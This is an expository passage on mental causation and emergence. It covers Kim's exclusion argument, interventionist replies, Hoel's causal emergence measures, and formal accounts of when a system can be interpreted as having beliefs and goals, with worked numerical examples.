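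Backup causes are a harder problem. In a variant of Kim's example, the second child throws a stone only if the first does not. The first child throws, and her throw clearly breaks the bottle. But it fails the second condition, because without it the other child would have broken the bottle. "A child's throw" meets the conditions, so on a strict reading that was the cause and the first child's throw was not. List and Menzies set such cases aside to keep their account simple. Lewis dealt with them by tracing a chain from the throw to the breaking. Without the throw, the stone would not have been halfway to the bottle. Once it was halfway, the second child had lost her chance to throw, so the bottle would not have broken if the stone had not been there. But List and Menzies can't simply adopt this solution, because each link in a chain may be proportional to the next even though the first is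 not proportional to the last.

Another counterexample is a plant that dies if it gets no water or too much, but lives if it gets a moderate amount. Its owner gives it none, and it dies. Since it would also have died with too much water, the lack of water fails the second condition. Weslake thinks it obvious that not watering the plant killed it, and proposes that a cause need only make a difference compared with some alternative, not all of them. On this proposal, giving the plant no water rather than a moderate amount killed it, but giving it none rather than too much did not.

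On Weslake's proposal, the target's being crimson caused the pigeon to peck, because the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue one. Its being red was also a cause. We prefer to cite red, he says, because it gives a better explanation, one that applies to more situations, would still hold if the shade changed, and gives more information about which changes would stop the pigeon pecking. This seems right. Proportionality helps us choose which cause to mention, but it is a poor test of whether something is a cause at all. Jennie's belief can then be a cause without preventing her neural state from being one too.

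### Intervening on a belief

Weslake's "some alternative" comes from James Woodward, whose theory of causation is called interventionism. On this theory, X causes Y if there is a possible intervention on X that would change Y while the other relevant variables stay fixed. An intervention on X with respect to Y has to do four things:

- change X
- override X's usual causes
- affect Y only through X, if at all
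- be uncorrelated with Y's other causes

In a good drug trial, for example, researchers use a coin toss to decide who gets the drug, so doctors no longer choose the dose. A placebo prevents patients from recovering merely because they know they have been treated. And because the toss is random, it has no systematic connection with the patients' age or general health. (Weslake allows an intervention to influence X without completely overriding its usual causes.)

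Woodward (2014), in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, defends a reply to Kim that differs in some respects from List and Menzies's. He does not require causes to be proportional, so he does not need downward exclusion. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*, argue that his theory supports closure. An intervention that removed Jennie's belief would have to remove every neural state that could realise it, including the one she is in. If she then failed to reach, both the belief and the neural state would be causes. Kim's principle that one sufficient cause excludes another therefore fails.

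But Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* (2009), argued that on Woodward's original theory no one can intervene on a belief. Suppose an experimenter wants to test whether Jennie's belief causes her to reach. By supervenience, the experimenter can't change the belief without changing its neural basis. But the basis also causes the reach, by a route that doesn't go through the belief. So whatever the experimenter does to change the belief also affects the reach by this second route, and is correlated with another cause of the reach. It breaks the last two rules in the list, so it is not an intervention. If no one can intervene on Jennie's belief, then by Woodward's definition it causes nothing.

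Baumgartner's argument has weaker premises than Kim's. Gebharter makes a similar point about causal Bayes nets, diagrams that connect causes with probabilities. Once we know Jennie's exact neural state, learning what she believes does not help us predict whether she will reach. In a Bayes net, that is normally a reason not to draw an arrow from the belief to the reach. Gebharter's version does not require closure or a ban on two sufficient causes.

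### The amended definition

Woodward has responded by changing the rules for interventions so that an experimenter need not control for the physical basis of what she is changing. Baumgartner objected that an early version of this idea either did not apply to such cases or made the causal claims meaningless. His *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* (2013) discusses several later revisions.

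In *Exclusion Excluded*, Weslake (2024) proposes a more precise amendment. Two variables belong in the same causal model only if someone could in principle set each independently of the other. If Jennie's neural state guarantees her belief, no one could set them independently, so no model contains both. Weslake then says that an intervention must avoid other routes to the effect only when those routes appear in a model with the supposed cause. The neural state never appears in a model with the belief, so changing both together still counts as an intervention on the belief.

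We already reason this way about colours. To test whether red makes the pigeon peck, an experimenter replaces a crimson card with a blue one. It would be absurd to object that she should have kept the card crimson while making it blue. If we applied the original rule to every variable, nothing could be a cause, because for any candidate cause we can define another variable that guarantees it.

The amendment does not make beliefs causes under every theory of mind. Dualists think that a belief and a brain state could vary separately, so they have to allow both in one model. The fair test of the belief is then to change it while the brain stays the same. If closure is true, this change would make no difference to what Jennie's arm does, so the belief would not be a cause. The belief can therefore be a cause only because it depends on her brain.

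However, no experiment could decide between Weslake and an epiphenomenalist who accepts supervenience. Both expect Jennie to stop reaching when an experimenter removes her belief, since both expect her neural state to change too. They disagree about whether that result shows that the belief was a cause. Part of the dispute is whether a cause must count as a cause in every model that contains it and the effect, or whether one such model is enough. Weslake thinks one is enough. *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (Stern and Eva, 2023) distinguishes these two principles in discussing Gebharter's argument.

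That choice causes trouble when we turn to what beliefs are about. Putnam's Twin Earth example suggests that the content of Jennie's belief depends partly on her surroundings. If a model holds her neural state fixed, we can change the content only by changing her surroundings, and she reaches as before. If a model instead holds her surroundings fixed, we can change the content only by changing her neural state, and then she may not reach. The content is a cause in the second model, so by Weslake's rule it is a cause, even though changing it makes no difference in the first.

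Weslake admits that the same reasoning works for a pocket calculator. What its internal states mean depends on how they are arranged and how we interpret them. If we keep the interpretation fixed, we can change the meaning only by changing the arrangement, which may change the answer on the screen. Yet few people think that the meanings cause the answer. We can't simply reject this form of argument, because it also correctly shows that air helps a match to light. Changing the amount of air can affect whether the match lights, though only by changing the amount of oxygen. Weslake says that interventionists still have to explain how minds differ from calculators. Until they do, they have a better case that having a belief is a cause than that the belief's content is.

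### Beliefs defined by what they do

Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, accepts that difference-making probably solves the problem of multiple realisation, but thinks another remains. Many philosophers define mental states by their typical causes and effects, as Kim does with beliefs. But if being in pain partly consists of being in a state that typically makes people say "ouch", then saying that pain makes people say "ouch" is rather like saying that a pill makes people sleep because it has the power to do so.

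Beebee imagines defining a "letter-maker" as anything in a state that her presence at the computer typically helps to cause and that typically makes letters appear on her screen. Her cat is standing on the K key, so it is a letter-maker. If the cat had not been a letter-maker, no "k" would have appeared. But the cat's paw caused the letter, and counting "being a letter-maker" as a further cause would count the same thing twice.

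This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that whatever the effect depends on is a cause, but it may matter less for beliefs than it seems to. Beebee thinks that the event of someone being in pain can still be a cause, and that the property of being in pain can still be useful in explanations, even if the property itself isn't causally relevant. Fodor can avoid the problem in another way if beliefs are inner symbols, since a symbol could have a structure as well as a causal role.

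### Whether this changes what "cause" means

Kim would say this misses the point, because he was asking what produces Jennie's reach. List and Menzies reply that he never explains what production is. He takes the idea from Elizabeth Anscombe, who treated it as too basic to define. List and Menzies consider whether a cause produces its effect if it would lead to it under a wide range of conditions. A man who takes contraceptive pills will not become pregnant under any conditions, but the pills are not the cause. The example refutes only this account of production, and Kim could look for a better one.

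Still, difference-making is an ordinary sense of "cause", not one invented to save beliefs. Researchers look for it in drug trials, and people have it in mind when they say that neglect killed a plant, even though nothing passed from the missing water to the roots. Woodward argues in *Mechanisms revisited* that we can't describe how a mechanism behaves in purely mechanical terms, without saying which changes make a difference to which others. But when two children throw stones at a bottle, we also care which stone hit it. The word "cause" seems to cover both making a difference to an effect and producing it, and difference-making alone doesn't tell us what produces Jennie's arm movement. In *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism*, Woodward presents interventionism as a contribution to method rather than a theory of what causation ultimately is.

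Kim's worry was that without production Jennie might be only a spectator of her own arm. A football fan who wants the ball to go in is a spectator because the ball would have gone to the same place whatever he wanted. Jennie is not a spectator in this sense if giving her a different want would have sent her hand somewhere else. If some outside power had arranged for her arm to match her wants without the wants affecting it, changing a want from outside would reveal this, because her arm would move as before.

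## Can a coarse description carry more causation than the physics beneath it?

If Jennie's want makes a difference to what she does, we can still ask how much. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to measure this so that we can compare coarse and fine descriptions of the same system. He argues that a coarse description can have stronger causal relationships than the fine one, even though the fine states determine the coarse ones.

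### Effective information

*When the map is better than the territory* (2016) uses a measure called effective information. To calculate it, we start a system in a state chosen at random, with every state equally likely, let it take one step, and work out how many bits of information its next state carries about the starting state.

Hoel, in *A primer on causal emergence*, gives the example of a light switch. If the bulb is on whenever the switch is up and off whenever it is down, we can tell from the bulb how the switch was set, and the effective information is 1 bit. If the bulb stays off one time in five when the switch is up, the effective information falls to 0.61 bits. A dial with 256 positions, each giving a different brightness, has 8 bits.

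Noise lowers the figure, and so does merging, where several states lead to the same next state. Hoel measures the absence of noise as determinism and the amount of merging as degeneracy. For a system with n states:

- determinism = 1 − H(next | current) / log₂ n
- degeneracy = 1 − H(next) / log₂ n

H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. H(next | current) is our average uncertainty about the next state when we know the current one. H(next) is our uncertainty about the next state when we know only that someone picked the current state at random. Effective information is determinism minus degeneracy, multiplied by log₂ n.

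### Two systems with the same macro-law

In the four-state cycle, 0 goes to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 back to 0, while 3 stays at 3. In a funnel, 0, 1 and 2 all go to 0, and 3 again stays at 3. If A is {0,1,2} and B is {3}, both systems have the same macro-law, that A leads to A and B leads to B.

If we set each state of the funnel equally often, the next state is 0 three times in four and 3 one time in four. There is no noise, so the effective information is the entropy of that split, ¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4, or about 0.811 bits. If we set A and B equally often at the coarse level, we can identify which one we set from the next macrostate. The coarse description therefore has 1 bit of effective information, more than the fine one, which Hoel calls causal emergence.

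In the cycle, every state has exactly one predecessor, so we can infer from the next state which of the four we set, which gives 2 bits. Grouping the states leaves 1 bit, so the coarse description scores lower here.

By List and Menzies's test, being in A makes the difference to whether the system is next in A, in both the cycle and the funnel. On Hoel's measure, the same macro-law gains in the funnel and loses in the cycle because he changes the effect along with the cause. At the fine level he asks which of the four states comes next, and in the cycle that depends heavily on whether the system is now in 1 or 2. If we asked only whether A or B comes next, the fine description would carry 0.811 bits in both systems. So if we want to know why Jennie reached for the bowl, and not why each muscle fibre moved exactly as it did, effective information doesn't measure what we are asking about.

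### Contributions from several scales

In the first version of the theory, published in 2013, Hoel and his colleagues searched for the one scale with the most effective information. But people usefully describe a computer in terms of its circuits, its machine code and its operating system, and it is hard to see why only one of these should count.

The theory also missed some cases. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and each state leads at random to any member of its own group. The effective information is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two groups, so there is no gain, even though grouping the states has removed all the noise.

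*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) drops the factor of log₂ n and scores each scale by determinism minus degeneracy. The score runs from 0 to 1, and in the eight-state example it rises from one third to 1. The paper then follows a path of increasingly coarse descriptions and credits each with what it adds to the previous one's score.

The funnel scores 0.406 when its four states are kept separate. Grouping states 0 and 1 raises the score to 0.579, and adding state 2 to the group raises it to 1. The first scale therefore contributes 0.406, and the next two add 0.174 and 0.421, allowing for rounding. Under the 2013 theory, the coarse description would have displaced the fine one, much as a belief displaces its exact neural basis in List and Menzies's account. In the new version, both descriptions contribute.

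| System and description | Effective information | Determinism | Degeneracy | Score in the 2025 theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funnel, four states | 0.811 bits | 1 | 0.594 | 0.406 |
| Funnel, A and B | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cycle, four states | 2 bits | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cycle, A and B | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend this from one path to all paths. A grouping contributes only if it scores higher than every finer grouping on the way to it. Of the funnel's fifteen groupings, five contribute: the four separate states, the three groupings that pair two of the states 0, 1 and 2, and the grouping into A and B. In the cycle, only the grouping into four separate states contributes.

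### Why reversible systems have nothing to gain

The result for the cycle holds for any deterministic system with a finite number of states in which no two states lead to the same next state. If there are n states, they lead to n different states, so each state has exactly one predecessor. Setting the system to each state equally often therefore makes every next state equally likely, so H(next) is log₂ n. Since the current state fixes the next one, H(next | current) is zero.

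The effective information is then log₂ n, the most that n states can have. A coarser description with m states can have at most log₂ m, which is less. In the 2025 theory the fine description already scores 1, so a coarser one can equal it but can't add anything.

Newton's mechanics is reversible in this way, and so is quantum mechanics if the quantum state never collapses. Two different states of the world never become the same state, because we could run the equations backwards from any state to recover the earlier one. A pendulum looks like the funnel because it comes to rest at the same point no matter where it started, but the differences survive in the motion of the molecules in the air and the pivot. (Newtonian states form a continuum, so the formulas would need adapting, but the states still don't merge.) If fundamental physics is deterministic and reversible, then by these measures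 neither temperatures nor beliefs add anything to a complete physical description of the world.

Hoel accepts that the gain vanishes in such a system. He replies that only a model of the entire universe could be free of uncertainty, and that no one could intervene on the universe from outside, so the notion of causation would disappear from the model. The systems scientists study are open and noisy. A signal arriving at a neuron doesn't determine which ions will cross its membrane, because molecules jostle them unpredictably, but it may still be enough to make the neuron fire.

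How much a coarse description adds can depend on where we draw the system's boundary. Suppose we add noise to the cycle, so that 0, 1 and 2 each stay put with probability 0.2 and otherwise move on, as the states do in some of Jansma and Hoel's cycles. The fine description now scores only 0.73, and grouping the states into A and B adds 0.27. But suppose the noise comes from a counter outside the system, which runs repeatedly from 0 to 4 and stops the cycle from moving whenever it reads 0. If we include the counter in the system, there are twenty states, each leads to exactly one state, and no two lead to the same one, so the contribution of 0.27 disappears.

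Jennie's brain is an open system too. Blood, heat and light reach it from outside, so a description of her neurons alone would be noisy, and a coarser description might well score higher. But that would show only that the coarse description is better than an incomplete physical one. It wouldn't answer the objection that the complete physical causes leave beliefs with no causal role. Hoel's point that a complete physical model contains no causation might answer it, but that argument, like Russell's, doesn't depend on measuring anything.

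### Are the two levels compared fairly?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to the original theory in his 2017 piece *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. He discusses a larger, eight-state funnel from Hoel's work, in which seven states lead to the same state and the eighth stays put. Grouping the seven raises the effective information from about 0.54 bits at the fine level to 1 bit. Aaronson says this gain is only a matter of normalisation.

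In the four-state funnel, setting each microstate equally often puts the system in A three-quarters of the time. But Hoel calculates the coarse score by setting A and B equally often. If we keep the three-to-one weighting, the coarse description carries 0.811 bits, the same as the fine one. As long as the weights match, a coarse description cannot carry more information than the fine one, because anyone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate.

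Hoel replies that no one studies causes with Aaronson's weights. To find out whether a switch controls a bulb, we compare up with down, without testing one position more often because more arrangements of atoms correspond to it. He thinks we should run a separate randomised trial at each scale, and that using fine-scale weights lets information about the atoms leak into the coarse model.

This describes experimental practice well, but when researchers give half their patients a drug to find out what it does, that proportion is their choice, not a property of the drug. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) also reports the complaint that there is no empirical reason to prefer equal weights to any others.

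Hoel's later work relies less on equal weights. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) tested several measures of causation with three ways of weighting the interventions. Coarse descriptions could score higher than finer ones in every combination except overall effective information with naturally occurring weights. Hoel therefore says that his 2025 theory doesn't need equal weights, though he still recommends them.

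The funnel example supports his point, but it also shows where the remaining gain comes from. With the three-to-one weights, both descriptions carry 0.811 bits. The 2025 theory divides this by log₂ 4 = 2 at the fine level and by log₂ 2 = 1 at the coarse level, giving scores of 0.406 and 0.811. The coarse description scores twice as much for the same information because it has fewer states. The score is a reasonable measure of how close a description comes to having a perfect law with no merging, but it doesn't show that the coarse states carry any extra causation.

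In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) questions whether Hoel's theory is about causation or emergence, and concludes that it supports only epistemic emergence, in which the coarse description gives us a better causal explanation but gives the system no new causal powers. The funnel supports him, since we can calculate everything about A and B from what the four states do. Hoel agrees that the coarse states reduce to the fine ones, but thinks the drop in uncertainty is still a fact about the system's causes.

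### States with different effects

Another objection is that the measure can favour grouping states that have different effects. For example, doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but its two main components affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising the total depends on which component goes up.

Suppose a system has three states. State 0 goes to 0 or 1 with equal probability. State 1 goes to 0 or 1 with probability 0.4 each and to 2 with probability 0.2. State 2 stays put. The effective information is 0.73 bits with the states separate, and higher, at 0.76 bits, if we group 0 with 1. The coarse description implies that the group leads to 2 with probability 0.1, but state 0 never leads directly to 2, and state 1 does so with probability 0.2. The 0.1 figure comes entirely from giving states 0 and 1 equal weight.

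Hoel avoids this problem in his 2025 theory by discarding any grouping whose predictions don't exactly match the behaviour of the states inside it, so he would reject this one. Jansma and Hoel later dropped the requirement, saying that this made no significant difference to their results, though they don't show the data. The requirement does make a difference here, and it would matter for beliefs too, because the generalisations of everyday psychology have exceptions.

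The best scale may also depend on how often we look. Suppose a system in state 0 or 1 stays there with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches to the other, while a system in state 2 never leaves it. Over one step, the effective information is 1.10 bits with the states separate and 1 bit if we group 0 with 1. Over two steps, it is 0.98 bits with the states separate and still 1 bit with the group. We should therefore prefer the fine description if we check every step and the coarse one if we check every two steps. In the 2025 theory, the group contributes in both cases, 0.30 over one step and 0.38 over two, so this dependence on timing is a less serious problem.

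### Levels that run on their own

We could ask whether a coarse level is self-contained instead of whether it is stronger than the level below. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares a self-contained level to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, but not on the details of the transistors that store them.

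They define three kinds of closure:

- Informational closure: the microstate doesn't help anyone predict the macro-level who already knows that level's own past.
- Causal closure: interventions on macrostates are enough to control what happens at the macro-level. (This is different from the causal closure of physics.)
- Computational closure: the simplest machine that would generate the macro-level's behaviour is a coarse-graining of the simplest one that would generate the micro-level's.

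One can test for causal closure by grouping the system's possible pasts in two ways. The first groups macro-level histories that predict the same macro-level future, and the second groups micro-level histories that predict the same macro-level future. If both methods give the same groups, the micro-level history contains no further distinctions that matter to the macro-level. This supports claims about interventions only if the observer sees the whole system. Otherwise, it shows only what predicts what. According to the review *Emergence* (2025), informational and causal closure are equivalent, and they are harder to satisfy than computational closure.

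Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth have a similar idea, which they call dynamical independence. A macro-level is dynamically independent if knowing the micro-level's past doesn't help us predict the macro-level's future once we know the macro-level's own past. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) had earlier proposed measuring how much the micro-level helps with such predictions and looking for the coarse variables for which it helps least.

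A and B pass these tests in both the funnel and the cycle, so closure agrees with difference-making where effective information doesn't. But a description can pass without being useful. In the cycle, the awkward grouping of {0,3} as C and {1,2} as D also passes if the observer can use past observations, since two in a row reveal the microstate. She must then track four situations, as many as there are microstates.

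Closure is also very demanding in a deterministic world. The complete microstate determines what the macro-level will do next, so knowing it adds nothing to a prediction from the macro-level's own past only if that past also determines what happens next. A fully closed level therefore can't be random, however much of its past we take into account. Beliefs and wants almost certainly don't meet this standard. Jennie's blood vessels may show that she is about to have a stroke when nothing in her beliefs does. The psychological level is at best nearly closed, and the useful question is how much the physical details would improve our predictions.

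Hoel objects that closure shows only that a coarse description is a valid summary. In the cycle, A and B summarise perfectly but contribute nothing by his measure. The objection is fair if we want to know what the coarse level adds to the fine one. But people who ask whether beliefs matter often have a more practical question. If Jennie's flatmate wants to keep her away from the bowl, he can tell her that the peach has gone without knowing which of her neurons will change. This requires the psychological level to be fairly self-contained, but it doesn't require that level to be stronger than physics.

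### From small systems to beliefs

Researchers have applied the original theory to brain scans and models of gene networks, among other things, but the evidence for the new theory comes from small simulated systems. Jansma and Hoel describe their results as a proof of principle. They check every grouping only in systems of about eight states, which have 4,140 groupings. Their largest networks have 40 states and more than 10³⁵ groupings, so they sample those. The brain case in Rosas and colleagues uses a model of how neurons store and retrieve memories, not brain recordings.

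Measuring Jennie's brain would be much harder. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, and no one knows the probability of every transition between its states. Giving all the states equal weight would also be a strange way to study her, because almost all of them are patterns of firing that no living brain ever produces, and the result would depend mostly on those. We could restrict the calculation to states that occur in ordinary life, but then the score would depend on how we chose them.

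In *Now published*, Hoel suggests that free will requires a person's psychological states to contribute more to their behaviour than states at any other scale do. Jansma and Hoel similarly say that human freedom requires psychology to add significantly to the causal workings of the brain and body. They propose this as a condition for freedom and haven't measured whether anyone meets it.

Even a high score wouldn't show that the states were beliefs. A and B aren't about anything, and neither are the states of a light switch, which gets a perfect score. Effective information depends only on the chances of going from one state to another, so if Jennie had a duplicate on Twin Earth with the same brain, their brains would score the same even though their beliefs about water differ in content. To apply the measures to the belief that there is a peach in the bowl, a researcher would first have to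 decide which brain states count as having it. The measures could then help her test whether those states, taken together, behave in a lawful way.

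## Does physics fix which systems have beliefs and goals?

A thermostat switches the heating on when its sensor reads below 20 degrees, and off otherwise. We can say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and trusts its sensor. We can also say that it wants 22 degrees and believes the sensor reads 2 degrees low. Both descriptions predict the same switching at every temperature, so the thermostat's behaviour can't favour one over the other. Finding that the sensor is accurate doesn't help either, because on the second description the thermostat just has a false belief.

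We could usually tell the difference with a person. Suppose Jennie keeps her room at 20 degrees according to an old thermometer. If we show her that the thermometer is accurate and she then turns the heating up by two degrees, she probably wanted 22 all along. The thermostat can't learn anything about its sensor, so we can't run this test on it.

### A wall that runs a word processor

Philosophers have had a similar worry about computer programs. Many thought that having a mind might consist in running the right program. In 1988 Putnam argued against this view by claiming that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind.

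A simple program might take no input and alternate between two states, P and Q. A rock's atoms are always moving and its surroundings are always affecting it, so it is never in the same physical state twice. If we label its states at six successive moments r1 to r6, and define P as "r1, r3 or r5" and Q as "r2, r4 or r6", the rock goes through P, Q, P, Q, P, Q, just as the program requires. Different definitions would give any other sequence. John Searle, a philosopher who denied that running a program could ever be enough for having a mind, similarly said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules must match the program's steps. He concluded that whether an object is running a program depends on how someone interprets it, and is not a physical property of the object.

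Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program specifies what would happen for every combination of state and input, including those that never occur. Putnam's list covers only what the rock actually did. If a passing cloud had left the rock slightly cooler, its state would not have been on the list. Chalmers conceded that this requirement is not quite enough for programs without inputs, because any object containing a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings would still meet it. He therefore added that a program's state usually has many parts, like the contents of a computer's memory. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the object, and the object's parts must affect one another as the program specifies. A wall would almost certainly fail this test.

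This seems a good answer to Putnam and Searle, but it doesn't help with the thermostat. Both descriptions imply the same behavior at every temperature, including those the thermostat is never exposed to. They differ only on what its states are about, and two people can disagree about what a machine's states are about even when they agree on which program it runs.

### When a machine's states can count as beliefs

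We might narrow down the descriptions by requiring beliefs to change sensibly. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start with a machine whose state changes in response to inputs. An observer who wants to treat its states as beliefs has to supply a model of something hidden from the machine, which says how the hidden thing changes and what inputs it produces. She also has to supply an interpretation map, which matches each state of the machine to a probability for each state of the hidden thing. Suppose the machine is in state m, receives input i and moves to state m′. The interpretation is consistent only if

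- the probability of h according to m′ = P(h and i | m) / P(i | m)

Here h is a possible new state of the hidden thing, and the observer calculates the right-hand side from her model and the beliefs at m. The equation is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. It must hold for every state of the machine and every input that the beliefs allow for, so it covers the cases that never actually occur, which Chalmers cared about.

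One of their examples is a machine that receives two kinds of input and stores only how many more of one kind it has received than of the other. If we call the inputs heads and tails, we can interpret the machine as working out which of two coins someone is tossing. Suppose one coin lands heads two times in three and the other one time in three. Each head doubles the odds on the first coin, and each tail halves them. Starting from even odds, a lead of three heads makes the odds 8 to 1, whatever order the tosses came in, so the machine needs to store only the lead.

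A system can also have beliefs of this kind without any inputs. We can interpret the four-state cycle as tracking a traffic light that goes from red to green to amber and back to red. In states 0, 1 and 2 it is sure that the light is red, green and amber respectively. In state 3, which never changes, it gives each colour a probability of one third. Its beliefs always change correctly, though there may be no traffic light. The funnel, in which 0, 1 and 2 all lead to 0, doesn't allow this interpretation. State 0 leads to itself, so its belief has to stay the same while the light changes, which is correct only if it gives each colour a probability of one third. States 1 and 2 must also give each colour a probability of one third, because they lead to state 0.

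So a system's physics rules out some interpretations, and noise rules out many more. Virgo and colleagues show that if a machine with finitely many states can go from any state to any other on any input, however rarely, it has only trivial interpretations, in which its beliefs never change. This is a problem for interpreting brains, because even a tiny chance of every transition would leave Jennie with no beliefs. Virgo and colleagues expect that a similar condition exists for approximate updating, but they don't provide one.

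### The same machine with different goals

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add actions and goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem of choosing actions without knowing the full state of the world. The observer now also supplies a reward for each action in each state of the hidden thing. An interpretation is consistent if the machine's beliefs follow Bayes' rule and it always takes the action that is best according to those beliefs, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones. They propose using the word "agent" for the machine together with such an interpretation, not for the machine alone.

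Suppose the coin counter bets on the first coin whenever heads lead by three or more, and otherwise doesn't bet. The table shows how confident it is when one coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and the other one-third, and when the rates are three-quarters and one-quarter.

| Lead of heads | Confidence with coins of 2/3 and 1/3 | Confidence with coins of 3/4 and 1/4 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
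| 1 | 67% | 75% | No bet |
| 2 | 80% | 90% | No bet |
| 3 | 89% | 96% | Bet |
| 4 | 94% | 99% | Bet |

With the first pair of coins, the betting makes sense if the machine would win £1 for being right and lose £6 for being wrong, since it should then bet only when the odds are better than 6 to 1. With the second pair, it makes sense if the machine would lose £20 for being wrong. So we can describe the machine as moderately confident and moderately afraid of losing, or as very confident and very afraid of losing. Opening it up wouldn't show which description is right, because we already know exactly how it works.

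Neither description requires the coins to exist. Biehl and Virgo distinguish consistent beliefs from correct ones, and their definition does not refer to the machine's real surroundings. We can even interpret a machine with no outputs as believing that it influences the world. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects interpretation maps to a result about controllers, which must deal with real surroundings.

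### Why every system qualifies

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider only a system's behaviour. They assume we know how likely the system is to take each action after every possible history, including histories that never occur. An observer imagines an environment that responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success, which the system may not notice. She can attribute this environment to the system if no other behaviour would have a better chance of at least one success in it. The environment represents the system's beliefs and its goal together, and there is no general way to separate the two.

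Every system passes this test, because the observer can imagine an environment in which the system fails whatever it does. All behaviour is equally good there, so the system's behaviour is optimal. But such an attribution doesn't help predict what the system will do. A more useful attribution would make the system's actual behaviour the only optimal behaviour.

The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that a system has an attribution of this kind if and only if it is deterministic. A system that tosses a coin between two actions is optimal only if both actions are equally good. It would then do just as well by always choosing one of them, so its behaviour can't be the only optimal one. For a deterministic system, we can always invent a suitable environment. For example, we can say that the thermostat believes it is in a lottery with a draw every minute. It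 has an even chance of winning each draw, but it permanently loses its place if it ever fails to switch the heating on below 20 degrees and off otherwise. If it never fails, it is certain to win eventually. If it first fails in the tenth minute, it has had only nine draws, and its chance of winning falls to 511 in 512. Any failure lowers its chance in this way, so following the rule every time is the only optimal behaviour.

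The same trick works for a rock, as long as its behaviour is deterministic. The rock can be interpreted as believing that it has no chance of success unless it does exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone would find it fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour this way, but they have no formal way to prefer a better explanation.

Their result shows that an attribution can pick out a single behaviour, but different attributions can pick out the same behaviour. For example, we can specify the thermostat's switching by saying that it wants 20 degrees and trusts the sensor, or that it wants 22 degrees and distrusts the sensor. The attribution involving the lottery also specifies the same switching.

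A system in a deterministic world can still behave randomly given only the inputs that an observer counts. The four-state system looked random to someone who saw only C and D and forgot what she had seen before. The result also changes if we compare a system only with others that have the same limitations. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never turns off, he misses both. His best plan is to toss a coin at each exit, which gives him a one in four chance of success. Among drivers without memory, only this random behaviour is optimal.

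### Updating as if one had not yet succeeded

McGregor and colleagues find that the attributed beliefs change by Bayes' rule as the system acts and receives inputs, but with a complication they call value-laden filtering. The observer has to update the attributed beliefs on what the system has seen and done, and also on the assumption that the system has not yet succeeded, even if it has.

For example, suppose Jennie wants to warn her flatmate at least once that the peach has gone off. She leaves him a message, which he has a 90% chance of hearing. If he hears it, he will go home to throw the peach away, and otherwise he will stay at the office. Jennie can make one more call. He is probably at home, but in that case he already knows about the peach, so she should ring the office. This makes her certain to succeed, whereas ringing home would leave her chance at 90%.

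Someone who came in at this point and thought Jennie was simply trying to reach her flatmate would conclude that she was sure he was at the office. Value-laden filtering produces the same belief, because it ignores the case in which the first message worked. On another attribution, only the first success counts. Jennie's beliefs then follow the ordinary version of Bayes' rule, and she still thinks her flatmate is probably at home. Both attributions fit her behaviour, so her behaviour doesn't even settle how her beliefs changed.

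McGregor and colleagues mention another limit on the beliefs they can attribute. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Both beliefs are true in exactly the same situations, so we can't use an imagined environment to tell them apart. To explain why Jennie takes longer to answer one question than the other, we need to know something about how she represents biscuits, which is what Fodor's theory is about.

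### Which description predicts better

Dennett thought we should treat something as an agent when doing so predicts it well. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. A device description says how a system responds to its immediate circumstances. An agent description gives it a goal and assumes that it usually takes the best available step towards it. If the observer has no preference between the two to begin with, then

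- P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

To get each probability on the right, she takes a weighted average over all the descriptions of that type.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. The possible devices determined each move from the last move and what was in front of the triangle. The odds in the table follow from the probabilities they report.

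| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | 300 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

They also had the triangle head for one balloon and then turn towards another. For the same moves, the odds were about 700 trillion to 1 that the triangle was an agent if the observer allowed for agents that change their goals, but about a trillion to 1 that it was a device if she assumed that agents never do.

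The observer makes other choices too. In the experiments, she considers only four goals and assumes that the triangle knows the layout of the grid, so she never has to separate its goals from its beliefs. If she instead considers every description that a computer could follow and favours the shorter ones, any agent can be described as a device almost as briefly as it can be described as an agent, because the device description can include a general program for working out what agents do. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. This might favour agents too much, since the calculation ignores the computing time they need for planning, so they suggest giving agents a handicap.

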